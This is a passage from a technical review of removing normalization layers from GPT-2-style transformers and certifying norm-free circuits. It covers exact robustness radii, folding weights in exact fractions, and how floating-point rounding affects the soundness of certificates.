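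That network also shows that a network can be easy to verify but often wrong. The search found 86 of the 100 images robust, but only 27 were both robust and correctly classified. Another drawback of retraining is that everything must be proved again.

Later methods mostly put the verifier's bound into the training loss. Mao and colleagues cite such work from 2021 to 2025 and observe that existing efforts use single-neuron relaxations. They expect training with multi-neuron relaxations to be more effective but leave the algorithms to future work.

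For BandNorm, the penalty should use the distance of the mass from the band limits and, outside the band, the comparisons in the projection. Penalizing every sign inside the band would distort the network to protect comparisons that have no effect. The training Somani describes includes no such penalty, so the penalty's effect on language modelling or on the task circuits is untested. To pass at ε = 0.01, the unstable inputs would have to be more than ten times as far from the nearest boundary as they are now.

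### Choosing a method

The one-dimensional example shows roughly how large a radius each method can certify. At r = 0.004, the branch certificate proves a radius of 0.004, the Lipschitz bound and region search both prove 2.004, and a full split proves the true radius, 4.004. The ranking can differ in other networks, but the methods that need the least compute should run first, since each leaves fewer inputs for the next.

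| Situation | Method | Price | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BandNorm, mass well inside the band, signs at risk | merge branches with the same formula | one comparison per band limit | mass within εd/2 of a limit |
| Few comparisons at risk | region search | one pass per region | a tie point outside its own region, or a queue that keeps growing |
| Many comparisons at risk, large margin | convex relaxation, or the Lipschitz bound if the lift stays inactive | a looser bound | a bound of zero or less with no real violation behind it |
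| Every input needs a verdict | branch-and-bound, with a case-tree certificate | up to 2ᴺ cases | a timeout with leaves still open |
| Final LayerNorm or RMSNorm | multiply the margin by the scale | almost none if κ = 0 | negative κ and a bound just short of ε |
| Retraining is acceptable | penalty on distance to branch boundaries | possible loss of accuracy, new proofs | the count of unstable inputs does not fall |

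## Removing normalization from a transformer

The remedies so far keep the normalization layer and change the proof or the weights. Another option is to remove the layer, which also removes its branches. Language models usually need normalization during training, so the common approach is to train with LayerNorm first, then replace each LayerNorm with a fixed affine map and fine-tune the network briefly so that it adjusts to the change.

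### Freezing the standard deviation

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made LayerNorm affine by replacing the standard deviation σ with a constant σ̄ in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters:

frozen(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

The constant σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the layer's inputs over a sample of text. If we absorb the division by σ̄ into γ, the frozen layer computes the same formula as BandNorm does while its masses lie within the band. The frozen layer uses this formula for every input, so it has no branch boundary.

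A constant can replace σ because σ varies little between most tokens. The exceptions are the first token of a sequence and the end-of-text token, which have much larger standard deviations. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the usual.

### Why removing every layer at once fails

When Heimersheim froze all the LayerNorms at once, the loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning could not repair the network. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the network did much worse than guessing.

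The unusual tokens suggest an explanation, though it is unproven. LayerNorm divides each vector by its own σ, so a first token with ten times the usual spread still reaches the next component at the usual size. A frozen layer divides by σ̄ instead, so the same token arrives ten times too large. The component may then add an oversized result to the residual. The next frozen layer does not shrink that result either, so the error can grow from layer to layer.

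Normalization is easier to remove from some inputs than from others. An attention layer computes queries and keys, which set the weights of its mixture, and values, which are the vectors it mixes. The weights stay between 0 and 1 however large the queries and keys become, but oversized values pass straight into the output. Consistent with this, Baroni and colleagues could in some runs remove the LayerNorms for queries and keys from every block at once, and likewise those before the MLPs, but they always had to leave gaps between removals of the value LayerNorms. Exploding gradients were also most common while they were removing the value LayerNorms.

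### The removal schedule

Baroni and colleagues developed Heimersheim's method into a schedule that works for all four sizes of GPT-2. They split the single LayerNorm before each attention layer into two copies, one for queries and keys and one for values.

1. Fine-tune briefly with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Freeze the LayerNorm before the first block's MLP at the average σ of the current text, and fine-tune for a few steps. Do the same for the second block, and so on to the last.
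3. Go through the blocks again, freezing the LayerNorms for queries and keys.
4. Go through them a third time, freezing those for values.
5. Freeze the final LayerNorm, before the unembedding, and fine-tune a little longer.

The loss usually jumps after a removal and then comes down again. The gaps between removals are fixed in advance at two to six steps, whether or not the loss has settled. GPT-2 small has 37 LayerNorms to remove after the split, all removed between steps 20 and 104 of 300. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 145, and the last one is removed at step 722 of 800. Each step covers about half a million tokens. XL therefore needed about 2.6 times as much text as small for 12 times as many parameters, and it took 26 GPU-hours compared with 1.5 for small.

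To keep this stable, they added an auxiliary loss to the training objective:

auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the vector at one position, just before the final LayerNorm, and σ̂ is the average of σ over ordinary positions, which exclude the first token and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to those excluded tokens. If σ̂ is 1, an ordinary token with σ = 1.1 adds 0.01 to the sum and a first token with σ = 10 adds 81, so the penalty acts almost entirely on the outliers. The weight λ ranges from 0.1 for small and medium down to 0.01 for XL.

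Heimersheim had instead given the outlier tokens a second constant, which he phased out at the end. An early protocol without the auxiliary loss worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models. In the finished GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector keeps a length of roughly 300 to 500 in every layer. The lengths also evened out in runs without the auxiliary loss, so the frozen layers alone seem to cause this.

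### What removal costs

A network without LayerNorm should be compared with one that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. Fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, improves the original GPT-2 models, and this gain can hide the harm from removing LayerNorm. The XL network without LayerNorm even looks better than the original XL. The table gives the losses that Baroni and colleagues measured on held-out OpenWebText.

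| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | +0.0671 |
| Medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | +0.0252 |
| Large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | +0.0144 |
| XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | +0.0253 |

A rise of 0.0253 in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by 2.5%. For GPT-2 small, it falls by 6.5%. Heimersheim got a smaller gap for GPT-2 small, with a loss of 3.000 against 2.966 with normalization, after fine-tuning on almost four times as much text. More fine-tuning may not close the gap, though, because Baroni and colleagues extended theirs and the gap stayed about the same. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the network from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He does not expect developers of commercial models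 to accept this, but his aim was a model that is easier to study.

The procedure also changes how the network works inside. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. GPT-2 medium became more confident and less well calibrated than the original, although GPT-2 XL lost little calibration. Certain neurons in GPT-2's last MLP lower the network's confidence by lengthening the residual, which makes the final LayerNorm shrink everything else. Without that LayerNorm, these neurons have no effect. Since a certificate covers only one checkpoint, a proof for the converted network does not apply to the original GPT-2.

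### Three sequences with enormous losses

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130.2 on The Pile, a more varied text collection, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned control. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three sequences out of 10,000. The evaluation covered 10.2 million tokens, so these three must have averaged a loss of more than 400,000 per token, and the worst tokens reached about 5 million.

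The high losses began at a form feed, a tab and a line break, each directly after another line break. The network was fine-tuned on OpenWebText, which doesn't contain these tokens or combinations. A loss of 400,000 means that some wrong token scored about 400,000 higher than the right one. A final LayerNorm makes this practically impossible because it fixes the vector's length before applying the learned scale and shift. The frozen map doesn't limit an outlier's size.

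After all sequences containing tokens absent from OpenWebText were removed, the converted XL had a loss of 2.3992, against 2.3821 for the control. The failure is rare but severe, and the average loss on familiar text does not reveal it.

### Turning all the layers down together

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed all the layers simultaneously, which suggests that the abrupt change does the damage. Their layer mixes the two formulas:

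output = β + g · γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (x − μ)

The gate g is one number shared by the whole network. It starts at 1, where the layer is an ordinary LayerNorm, and falls smoothly to 0, where the layer is affine. The scale γ̃ starts as a copy of γ and keeps training.

The constant c serves the same purpose as 1/σ̄, but it is chosen by least squares, which gives outliers more weight. Suppose 99 tokens have σ = 1, one has σ = 10, and γ is 1 in every coordinate. The average σ is 1.09, so 1/σ̄ is 0.92. The least-squares value is the sum of the σ's divided by the sum of their squares, 109/199, or 0.55, which is about 40% lower than 1/σ̄.

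Removing the final LayerNorm causes a separate problem, because training can then reduce the loss simply by lengthening the last residual. LayerNorm prevents this by keeping the scores independent of the residual's length. If the right token scores 2 and its only rival 0, the loss is 0.127, and doubling both scores cuts it to 0.018 without changing which token scores higher. Kanavalau and colleagues saw the scores grow rapidly for this reason and stopped the growth with a penalty that holds the residual's standard deviation near a fixed number. Baroni and colleagues instead used a target, σ̂, that is averaged over the current text, so it can drift along with the network.

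On OpenWebText, fully norm-free GPT-2 models perform about the same as before. The gated version has a lower loss than the earlier version for small and large, and a higher loss for medium and XL (2.5305 against 2.5052). On The Pile, the gated XL had a loss of 2.65, compared with 130 for the earlier XL. That is encouraging, but it is still 0.18 above the control, and Kanavalau and colleagues call robustness to outliers an open question.

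### Somani's norm-free network

Somani trained a network the size of GPT-2 small with LeakyReLU and sparsemax, then removed its normalization. Sparsemax replaces softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax uses exponentials, whereas sparsemax picks the set of nonnegative weights summing to 1 that is nearest to the scores, so it is piecewise affine in the scores.

The network had 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. Fine-tuning took 5,000 steps and about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly eight times as much text as Baroni and colleagues used for GPT-2 small. All the standard deviations were fixed by step 3,400. Each layer kept its own constant, from about 0.031 in the early layers to 0.303 near the output, so a single value for the whole network would have been far off for some layers. Somani does not report the order of removal or an auxiliary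 loss, which makes the run hard to reproduce from the paper alone.

The loss was 0.0087 higher than that of the network Somani started from. The table compares Somani's variants with an ordinary GPT-2 that came from the same training pipeline and had a loss of 3.1340.

| Network | Loss above the baseline |
|---|---|
| Sparsemax, LayerNorm kept | +0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed | +0.0716 |
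| BandNorm, otherwise like the baseline | +0.1840 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | +0.1960 |

Removing normalization added 0.0087 to the norm-free network's deficit in loss, and the other 0.0629 of the 0.0716 total was there before the removal. The last row is the closest comparison for BandNorm because that network has the same attention and activation function. Its loss is 0.124 higher than the norm-free network's. The gap also appears in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity is 61.9 for BandNorm alone and 53.0 for the baseline.

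The comparison favours removal in one respect, because the norm-free network spent most of its training with LayerNorm and kept the benefit, while the BandNorm networks trained from scratch. The figure of 0.0087 also lacks the kind of control Baroni and colleagues used. If the starting network had trained for the same 5,000 steps with its LayerNorms, its loss might have fallen, and the increase in loss due to removal would then be larger than 0.0087.

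Each of Somani's figures comes from a single run, and Baroni and colleagues also report one converted model per size. The best available guide to run-to-run variation comes from Kanavalau and colleagues, who trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with six seeds per configuration. The standard deviation of the loss across seeds was between 0.001 and 0.004. If larger networks vary by similar amounts, the gap of 0.124 is far too large to be chance, but the gap of 0.0087 is only a few times that standard deviation.

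### Folding the fixed maps

A frozen LayerNorm is still a separate step in the program, but the next layer can absorb it, because one affine map followed by another is a single affine map. If the next layer computes Wx + b and the frozen layer computes Ax + β, the combined layer is

W(Ax + β) + b = (WA)x + (Wβ + b).

The matrix A centres and scales its input. The entry of A in row i and column j is −γᵢ/(dσ̄), with γᵢ/σ̄ added on the diagonal.

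In an example with d = 2, σ̄ = 0.5, γ = (1, 2) and β = (0, 1), the next layer adds its two inputs, so W = (1, 1) and b = 0. For x = (3, 1) the mean is 2. Centring gives (1, −1), dividing by 0.5 gives (2, −2), and the learned scale and shift give (2, −3), so the next layer returns −1. After folding, A has rows (1, −1) and (−2, 2), WA is (−1, 1) and the new constant is 1, so the folded layer also returns −3 + 1 + 1 = −1.

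The frozen maps before attention fold into the query, key and value matrices, those before an MLP fold into its first matrix, and the final one folds into the unembedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the unembedding needs its own copy for folding, plus a constant for each token.

### A false mismatch in 16-bit arithmetic

The folded network should compute exactly what the unfolded one does, but when Somani compared them under bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, individual values differed by apparently large amounts. Folding changes the order of the operations, which affects the result in rounded arithmetic. Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. For example, (200 + 0.4) − 200 is 0 because 200.4 rounds to 200, while (200 − 200) + 0.4 is about 0.4.

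A careless comparison could therefore lead one to reject a correct fold, or to loosen the tolerance until it also accepts a wrong one. Somani's remedy was to compute the folded weights in 64-bit arithmetic and run both networks in 32-bit arithmetic for the comparison. The mismatch then vanished. The fold has to pass four checks:

- the largest absolute difference between corresponding values;
- the relative ℓ2 difference, which is the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the original vector;
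- how often the two networks rank the same token first;
- the loss on evaluation text.

If any check misses its threshold, the procedure rejects the fold. Somani doesn't state the thresholds in the paper, so anyone repeating the work has to set them. The procedure exports the weights as exact fractions for the verifier only after the fold passes every check.

The order matters because a proof about the exported copy does not establish anything about the trained network if the fold is wrong. An implementer could also fold in exact fractions, since A and W contain only rational numbers once the constants are stored. The folded and unfolded maps would then be equal, and any difference in their outputs would come from rounding when the network runs.

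### Other ways to do without LayerNorm

A small network may never need normalization, and Somani's norm-free network is one example. Baroni and colleagues mention TinyModel, a four-layer language model that its developer trained from scratch without normalization, but they expect this to work only for small models. The TinyStories experiments instead started with normalization and turned it off during training. The fully norm-free models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, ended with losses 0.8% to 1.8% above the baseline. Training was less reliable, and the figure for the 9-million-parameter model excludes one of six runs because its loss was unusually high.

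One can also replace LayerNorm with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Dynamic Tanh computes tanh(αx) with a learned α, then applies a learned scale and shift. According to Kanavalau and colleagues, it performs competitively in several transformer settings. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) cites another variant, a bounded hyperbolic tangent for large language models. These functions don't depend on σ, but they are still nonlinear, so they can't be folded into the next layer, and tanh has no exact encoding in linear arithmetic.

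A final Dynamic Tanh layer would still be easy to handle if we only needed final-residual robustness. Each coordinate affects the margin separately and tanh is increasing, so the lowest margin in an ℓ∞ ball occurs where each coordinate moves by ε in the direction that lowers its term. A verifier only has to evaluate that corner, using safe bounds on tanh. The nonlinearity is harder to handle in earlier layers.

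The table lists the replacements that Somani tried, including BandNorm and the two failed designs already described.

| Replacement | Outcome | Somani's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DyTNorm | diverged | no centring and no control of scale |
| First piecewise-linear version | diverged | the scaling factor jumped between values |
| Second version, with a clamp that leaks beyond its limits | diverged | the residual could keep growing |
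| Third version, with a hard clamp | stable, high loss | clamping each coordinate damaged the representations |
| BandNorm | stable, +0.184 | controls the total mass instead of each coordinate |

Others have trained successfully with Dynamic Tanh, so the first failure does not show that the method fails in general. Somani's variant or training recipe may have caused it.

### Larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a removal of normalization from a pretrained model larger than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and is small by current standards. Baroni and colleagues argue that larger models should be feasible because the text needed for fine-tuning grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The evidence for that trend is weak, since it comes from only four sizes of one model family. Moving from medium to large and XL also took extensive tuning of the schedule.

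Experiments on GPT-2 don't cover some of the difficulties of newer models. Kanavalau and colleagues note that modern language models can produce very large activation outliers, a regime they did not study. They also note that their results don't establish that the same schedule works for billion-parameter pre-training, deeper networks or longer contexts. Many newer models use RMSNorm, whose frozen version is simpler than LayerNorm's because it only rescales each coordinate, but the largest RMSNorm model they converted had 30 million parameters.

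## Computing the certificate of a norm-free model

Once the frozen final map is folded into the unembedding, there is no branch boundary between the final residual and the scores for a perturbation to cross. The branch certificate therefore needs only the margin check, one of its usual two steps, and that check is exact at every radius.

### The exact radius

Write u_t and b_t for the folded unembedding row and constant of token t, so that its score at the final residual r is u_t·r + b_t. Let y be the highest-scoring candidate token at r. For each competitor t, define

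w_t = u_y − u_t

m_t = w_t·r + b_y − b_t

Here m_t is the margin of y over t. A perturbation η changes it to m_t + w_t·η, however large η is. The radius is

ρ = the smallest value of m_t / ‖w_t‖₁ over all competitors t.

If we count a tie as a changed decision, the decision stays the same under every perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most ε exactly when ε < ρ. Somani uses this formula for norm-free circuits. The formula needs a proof in both directions.

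Suppose first that ε < ρ. As in the margin check, the margin over each competitor t falls by at most ε‖w_t‖₁, which is less than m_t. Every margin therefore stays positive, and the model still predicts y.

Suppose that ε ≥ ρ, and let t be the competitor with the smallest ratio. Moving each coordinate of r by ρ against the sign of the same coordinate of w_t lowers the margin by ρ‖w_t‖₁ = m_t, which produces a tie inside the ball. If ε > ρ, moving each coordinate by ε instead puts t ahead of y.

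Three special cases need a rule:

- If two tokens already tie for the highest score at r, then ρ = 0 and there is nothing to certify.
- If ε equals ρ, the worst perturbation gives a tie. The strict inequality refuses to certify that one radius, so the network's tie-breaking rule doesn't matter.
- If w_t = 0, the two tokens have identical rows and no perturbation can change the margin between them. When that margin is positive, the ratio counts as infinite.

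This formula's advantage is mainly over BandNorm. With a final LayerNorm and no constant terms in the margin, the exact radius was already w·r/‖w‖₁. Freezing σ multiplies the margin and w by the same number, so the radius at a given residual stays the same. Freezing σ helps more when the margin contains a constant, because a negative constant forced a choice between a search over corners and a looser bound.

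### Half-spaces and other perturbation sets

The proof used the ℓ∞ ball only to bound how far w_t·η can fall. We derived the extension to other perturbation sets; it is not Somani's.

For a fixed residual, the perturbations that leave y in the lead are those satisfying

w_t·η > −m_t for every competitor t.

Each condition describes a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The safe set is the intersection of these half-spaces. This set does not depend on a perturbation norm, so a verifier can compute and store the pairs (w_t, m_t) once, before anyone chooses which perturbations to test.

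The test uses the support function of a set K, which gives the largest value that a linear expression takes on K:

h_K(v) = the largest value of v·η over all η in K.

Let K be a closed, bounded, convex set of perturbations with support function h_K. The largest drop in the margin over competitor t is h_K(−w_t), so K lies inside the safe set exactly when m_t > h_K(−w_t) for every t. If K is a ball of radius ε, h_K(−w_t) is ε times the dual norm of w_t, and dividing m_t by that norm gives a radius for each t, as before.

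Take w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) with a margin of 0.25 and one competitor.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Radius | Smallest perturbation that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
| ℓ2 | √0.38 ≈ 0.616 | 0.41 | about (−0.33, 0.20, −0.13) |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

The ℓ1 radius is twice the ℓ∞ radius, but neither ball contains the other. The point (0.4, 0, 0) lies only in the ℓ1 ball, and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) lies only in the ℓ∞ ball. Keeping only one radius therefore discards information contained in the half-space.

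K can have shapes other than a ball. If each coordinate i has its own limit εᵢ, perhaps because some coordinates of the residual normally vary more than others, the largest fall is the sum of the products εᵢ|wᵢ|. If K consists of all mixtures of a few listed vectors, the largest fall occurs at one of those vectors. This second choice of K would suit questions about a component that the circuit leaves out, because testing the vectors the component would have added on various inputs also covers every mixture of them.

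Limits can also be combined. In the example, suppose that no coordinate may move by more than 0.35 and that the absolute changes may add up to at most 0.55. Under either limit alone, a tie is possible, since 0.35 exceeds the ℓ∞ radius and 0.55 exceeds the ℓ1 radius. Under both limits, the worst perturbation moves the first coordinate by 0.35 and the second by the remaining 0.2. This lowers the margin by 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.235, which is too little to change the decision.

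When linear inequalities describe K, as they do here, a short certificate can accompany the verdict. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, defines an entailment certificate as a list of nonnegative multipliers that combine known inequalities into the one to be proved. For the two limits above, three inequalities are enough:

- 0.25 times (−η₁ + η₂ − η₃ ≤ 0.55)
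- 0.05 times (−η₁ + η₂ + η₃ ≤ 0.55)
- 0.2 times (−η₁ ≤ 0.35)

The inequalities add up to −0.5η₁ + 0.3η₂ − 0.2η₃ ≤ 0.235. The left side is the fall in the margin, so the margin always falls by less than 0.25.

### The small network without normalization

Somani retrained the small quotation-and-bracket network without normalization layers and checked it at the four radii where the verifier had returned "unknown" for the BandNorm retrain. The verifier proved the norm-free network robust at all four.

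This is one retrained network, and the digit classifiers that Le and Cao trained show how much certified robustness can depend on the seed. Removing the norm guarantees a decisive answer for every seed, because the verdict "branch-unstable" can no longer occur. Another seed could still give margins too small for ε = 0.01, and the verifier would then return a counterexample.

Removing the layer also reduced the number of assertions, which are the constraints the solver has to take into account. On the same five-edge quotation circuit, the encoding fell from about 113,000 assertions per edge to about 66,000, a drop of 42%. Somani attributes about 50 assertions to each copy of BandNorm, so the saving corresponds to roughly 940 copies per edge, presumably because the encoding repeats the layer for many inputs and token positions. A later version of the network, with attention replaced by a symbolic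 program, needed about 31,000 assertions per edge, but that circuit has different edges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

The robustness check for a norm-free network does not use a solver. The smaller encoding helps in checking the other circuit properties, such as whether every edge is necessary.

### A circuit at GPT-2 scale

The largest certificate in Somani's paper concerns a quote-closing circuit in the norm-free network the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit is a chain of three edges, from the token embeddings to the MLP of the first block, from there to one attention head in a later block, and from that head to the scores of the two quotation marks. Somani replaced this attention head with a short symbolic program that uses token identities and positions to choose which positions to read. The certificate therefore covers the modified network, with that head's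 remaining weights retrained to suit the program.

The domain D is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half of which require a single quotation mark and half a double one. All 1,280 were verified at ε = 0.01.

| Prompt | Radius ρ | Share of the margin that a perturbation of size 0.01 can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest radius | 0.01515 | 66% |
| Median | 0.02261 | 44% |
| Largest radius | 0.03640 | 27% |

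The whole property holds up to the smallest radius, so the same run proves robustness at any ε up to 0.0151. At ε = 0.02, the property would be false, with counterexamples on at most half of the prompts. A branch certificate does not provide this information about radii it fails to certify.

Because there are only two candidate tokens, the vector w is the same for every prompt apart from its sign, so each radius is the prompt's margin divided by the same number, ‖w‖₁. The largest radius is 2.4 times the smallest because the largest margin is 2.4 times the smallest. One vector of 768 numbers and 1,280 margins are enough to describe the safe sets of all 1,280 prompts. Changing the perturbation norm multiplies every radius by the same factor. For ℓ2, that factor is between 1 and √768 ≈ 27.7, so the smallest ℓ2 radius is between 0.015 and 0.42.

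Whether ε = 0.01 is a large perturbation depends on the scale of the residual. The frozen standard deviation near the network's output was about 0.303, so ε is about 3.3% of it. The circuit omits most of what the full network adds to the residual, so the circuit's residual may well vary less, which would make the same ε relatively larger.

The verification took 66.61 seconds, including 16 seconds of one-time preparation, which leaves about 40 milliseconds per prompt. An older encoding, which kept every intermediate value as a solver variable, took about 494 seconds to build for a single input, so 1,280 prompts would take a week. The folded run also settled the other three circuit properties, including edge necessity. Cutting any edge of a chain disconnects the scores from the prompt, and the decision was then wrong on exactly 640 prompts, one complete class.

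### Folding one prompt in exact fractions

Folding a prompt means running the circuit on it in exact arithmetic until only numbers remain.

The stored weights can be converted to fractions without loss because every binary floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1, for instance, is exactly 13,421,773/2²⁷. Sums and products of such fractions have the same form, although their numerators get longer.

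The procedure for one prompt is below. W1, b1, W2 and b2 are the MLP's weights and constants, and A and c define the affine map that the attention head applies to its input.

```
FOLD_AND_CERTIFY(prompt, ε):       # every number is an exact fraction

  h = embedding at each position
  a = W1 h + b1                    # inputs to LeakyReLU
  for each entry of a:
      keep it if it is >= 0, otherwise multiply it by α
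  v = W2 a + b2
  s = weighted sum of v over the positions the program selects
  r = A s + c                      # the final residual

  y = highest-scoring token in T at r
  ρ = smallest m_t / ‖w_t‖₁ over the other tokens t in T
  if ε < ρ:
      return VERIFIED, ρ
  return COUNTEREXAMPLE  −ε * sign(w_t)  for the t that gives ρ
```

The one-time preparation merges fixed maps, which spares the verifier from repeating those multiplications for every prompt.

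LeakyReLU is the only operation in the MLP that branches, and the verifier chooses each branch from the sign of a known fraction. With α = 1/8, the inputs 3/8, −1/4 and 0 become 3/8, −1/32 and 0. Because η enters only after the LeakyReLUs, the verifier doesn't have to prove that any LeakyReLU input keeps the same sign throughout a ball.

An input of exactly zero needs no special treatment either. The rule for positive inputs gives 0 and the rule for negative inputs gives α × 0 = 0, so both lead to the same residual. Gokavarapu proves for ReLU networks that two branches that differ in some units meet exactly where the inputs to those units are zero. If the perturbation entered before the LeakyReLU, a zero there would mean that the unperturbed input was on a branch boundary, so d_B would be 0 and a branch certificate could not prove any radius.

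The robustness formula does not itself require the symbolic program. On a fixed prompt, ordinary sparsemax weights are also fractions that a verifier could compute exactly, because sparsemax only sorts, adds and divides. Softmax weights generally can't be computed this way, because e raised to any nonzero fraction is irrational. Attention is hard for the solver when queries, keys and values are still variables that it has to multiply together.

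To check the folding code for bugs, Somani also encoded eight prompts in the old way, with all intermediate variables, and got identical fractions from both methods. This is good evidence that the folding code is right, but both methods start from the same exported weights, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in those weights.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can undermine a certificate both in the verifier's calculations and in the network when it runs. Using exact fractions removes rounding errors from the verifier's calculations.

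Those errors occur in leading tools. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on nine instances with known answers from the 2025 competition. They switched off the attack algorithms that usually look for a counterexample before the proof search begins. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each declared safe two networks that have counterexamples. Nine instances are too few to estimate an error rate, and α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where its attacks were active. But finding a counterexample with an attack doesn't show whether the proof search is sound, and a verifier has to rely on that search whenever the attack fails. Le and Cao note that some verdicts in the same competition changed when the organizers ran the same check on different hardware.

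A common remedy is interval arithmetic with directed rounding. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for every quantity, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, where it settled only one of the nine instances within five minutes. A norm-free final-residual certificate takes so little arithmetic to compute that the program can use exact fractions instead.

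### Rounding inside the network

The certificate applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* stresses that more precision in the verifier cannot close this gap, because the verifier would still analyse the exact network. The result of a sum can depend on the machine. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the result.

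How much this matters depends on the size of the rounding errors compared with the margins. Murray looked for failures of a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. For three image classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found inputs that the certifier had declared robust but on which the running network was not. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. At the radii people normally use for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificate for an ordinary test image.

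That reassurance applies to networks trained in the ordinary way. Murray also altered the digit classifier's weights to magnify its rounding errors about a million times. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. An exact certificate for a network from an untrusted source therefore needs a separate bound on rounding.

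One could instead verify the floating-point program directly, but the tools for this are not ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. Some of the properties in these programs hold in exact arithmetic but fail in floating point. For example, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

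A more practical option is to keep the exact certificate and subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin. Murray proves such a condition for ℓ2 perturbations of a network's input. Adapting it to the final residual is simple, and this version is derived here. Let e be a limit on how far rounding can move any coordinate of the final residual. Rounding before that point then acts like one more perturbation of r, which the certificate already covers. What remains is rounding in the unembedding. The decision is safe in the running network if, for every competitor t,

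m_t − (ε + e)‖w_t‖₁ − κ · Σ (|u_{y,i}| + |u_{t,i}|)(|rᵢ| + ε + e) > 0,

apart from a much smaller term for rounding the constants. The sum uses the absolute values of the two rows, where the exact certificate uses their difference, because the computer rounds the two scores separately and the errors need not cancel. The factor κ grows with the number of terms that each score adds up. For 768 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, it is about 0.00005.

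For the GPT-2-scale circuit, the prompt with the smallest radius has 0.00515 to spare at ε = 0.01. If we ignore the κ term, rounding could move every coordinate of its residual by that much without changing the decision. In 32-bit arithmetic, storing a number near 0.3 introduces an error of at most 0.000000015. In bfloat16, the error can reach 0.001, a fifth of the amount to spare, before any errors accumulate. The general bound also breaks down in bfloat16, where κ for 768 terms is about 19.

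Proving a value for e takes care because Murray's theorem for whole networks assumes activation functions that compute without rounding, as ReLU does. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by α, which generally rounds unless α is a power of two. But since D is finite and η enters only at the end, an implementer can instead measure e by running the deployed network on all 1,280 prompts and subtracting the exact residuals. Somani made a similar comparison of the candidate tokens' scores and found a maximum difference of 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ between the exact encoder and PyTorch. That figure depends on the hardware and the order of operations, so a measurement for a deployed system should be run on that system's hardware and allow for variation between runs.

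## Where the norm-free certificate stops

An exact certificate with an allowance for rounding can still prove less than its readers assume. A reviewer should check where the perturbation enters, what the property covers, what ε is measured against, which network the proof is about, and how many training runs the comparison uses. Most objections on these points can be answered, but sometimes the answer is to claim less or do more work.

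### Where the perturbation enters

Removing normalization solves the branch problem only for perturbations that enter at the final residual. Somani includes the perturbation's entry point in the claim, along with the domain and the candidate tokens.

A network with two LeakyReLU neurons and no normalization layer illustrates the difference. Let h be one number in the residual before an MLP, with h = 1 at the unperturbed input, and let α = 0.1. The neurons receive h and h − 2, and the margin is

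m(h) = 1 + LeakyReLU(h) − 4·LeakyReLU(h − 2).

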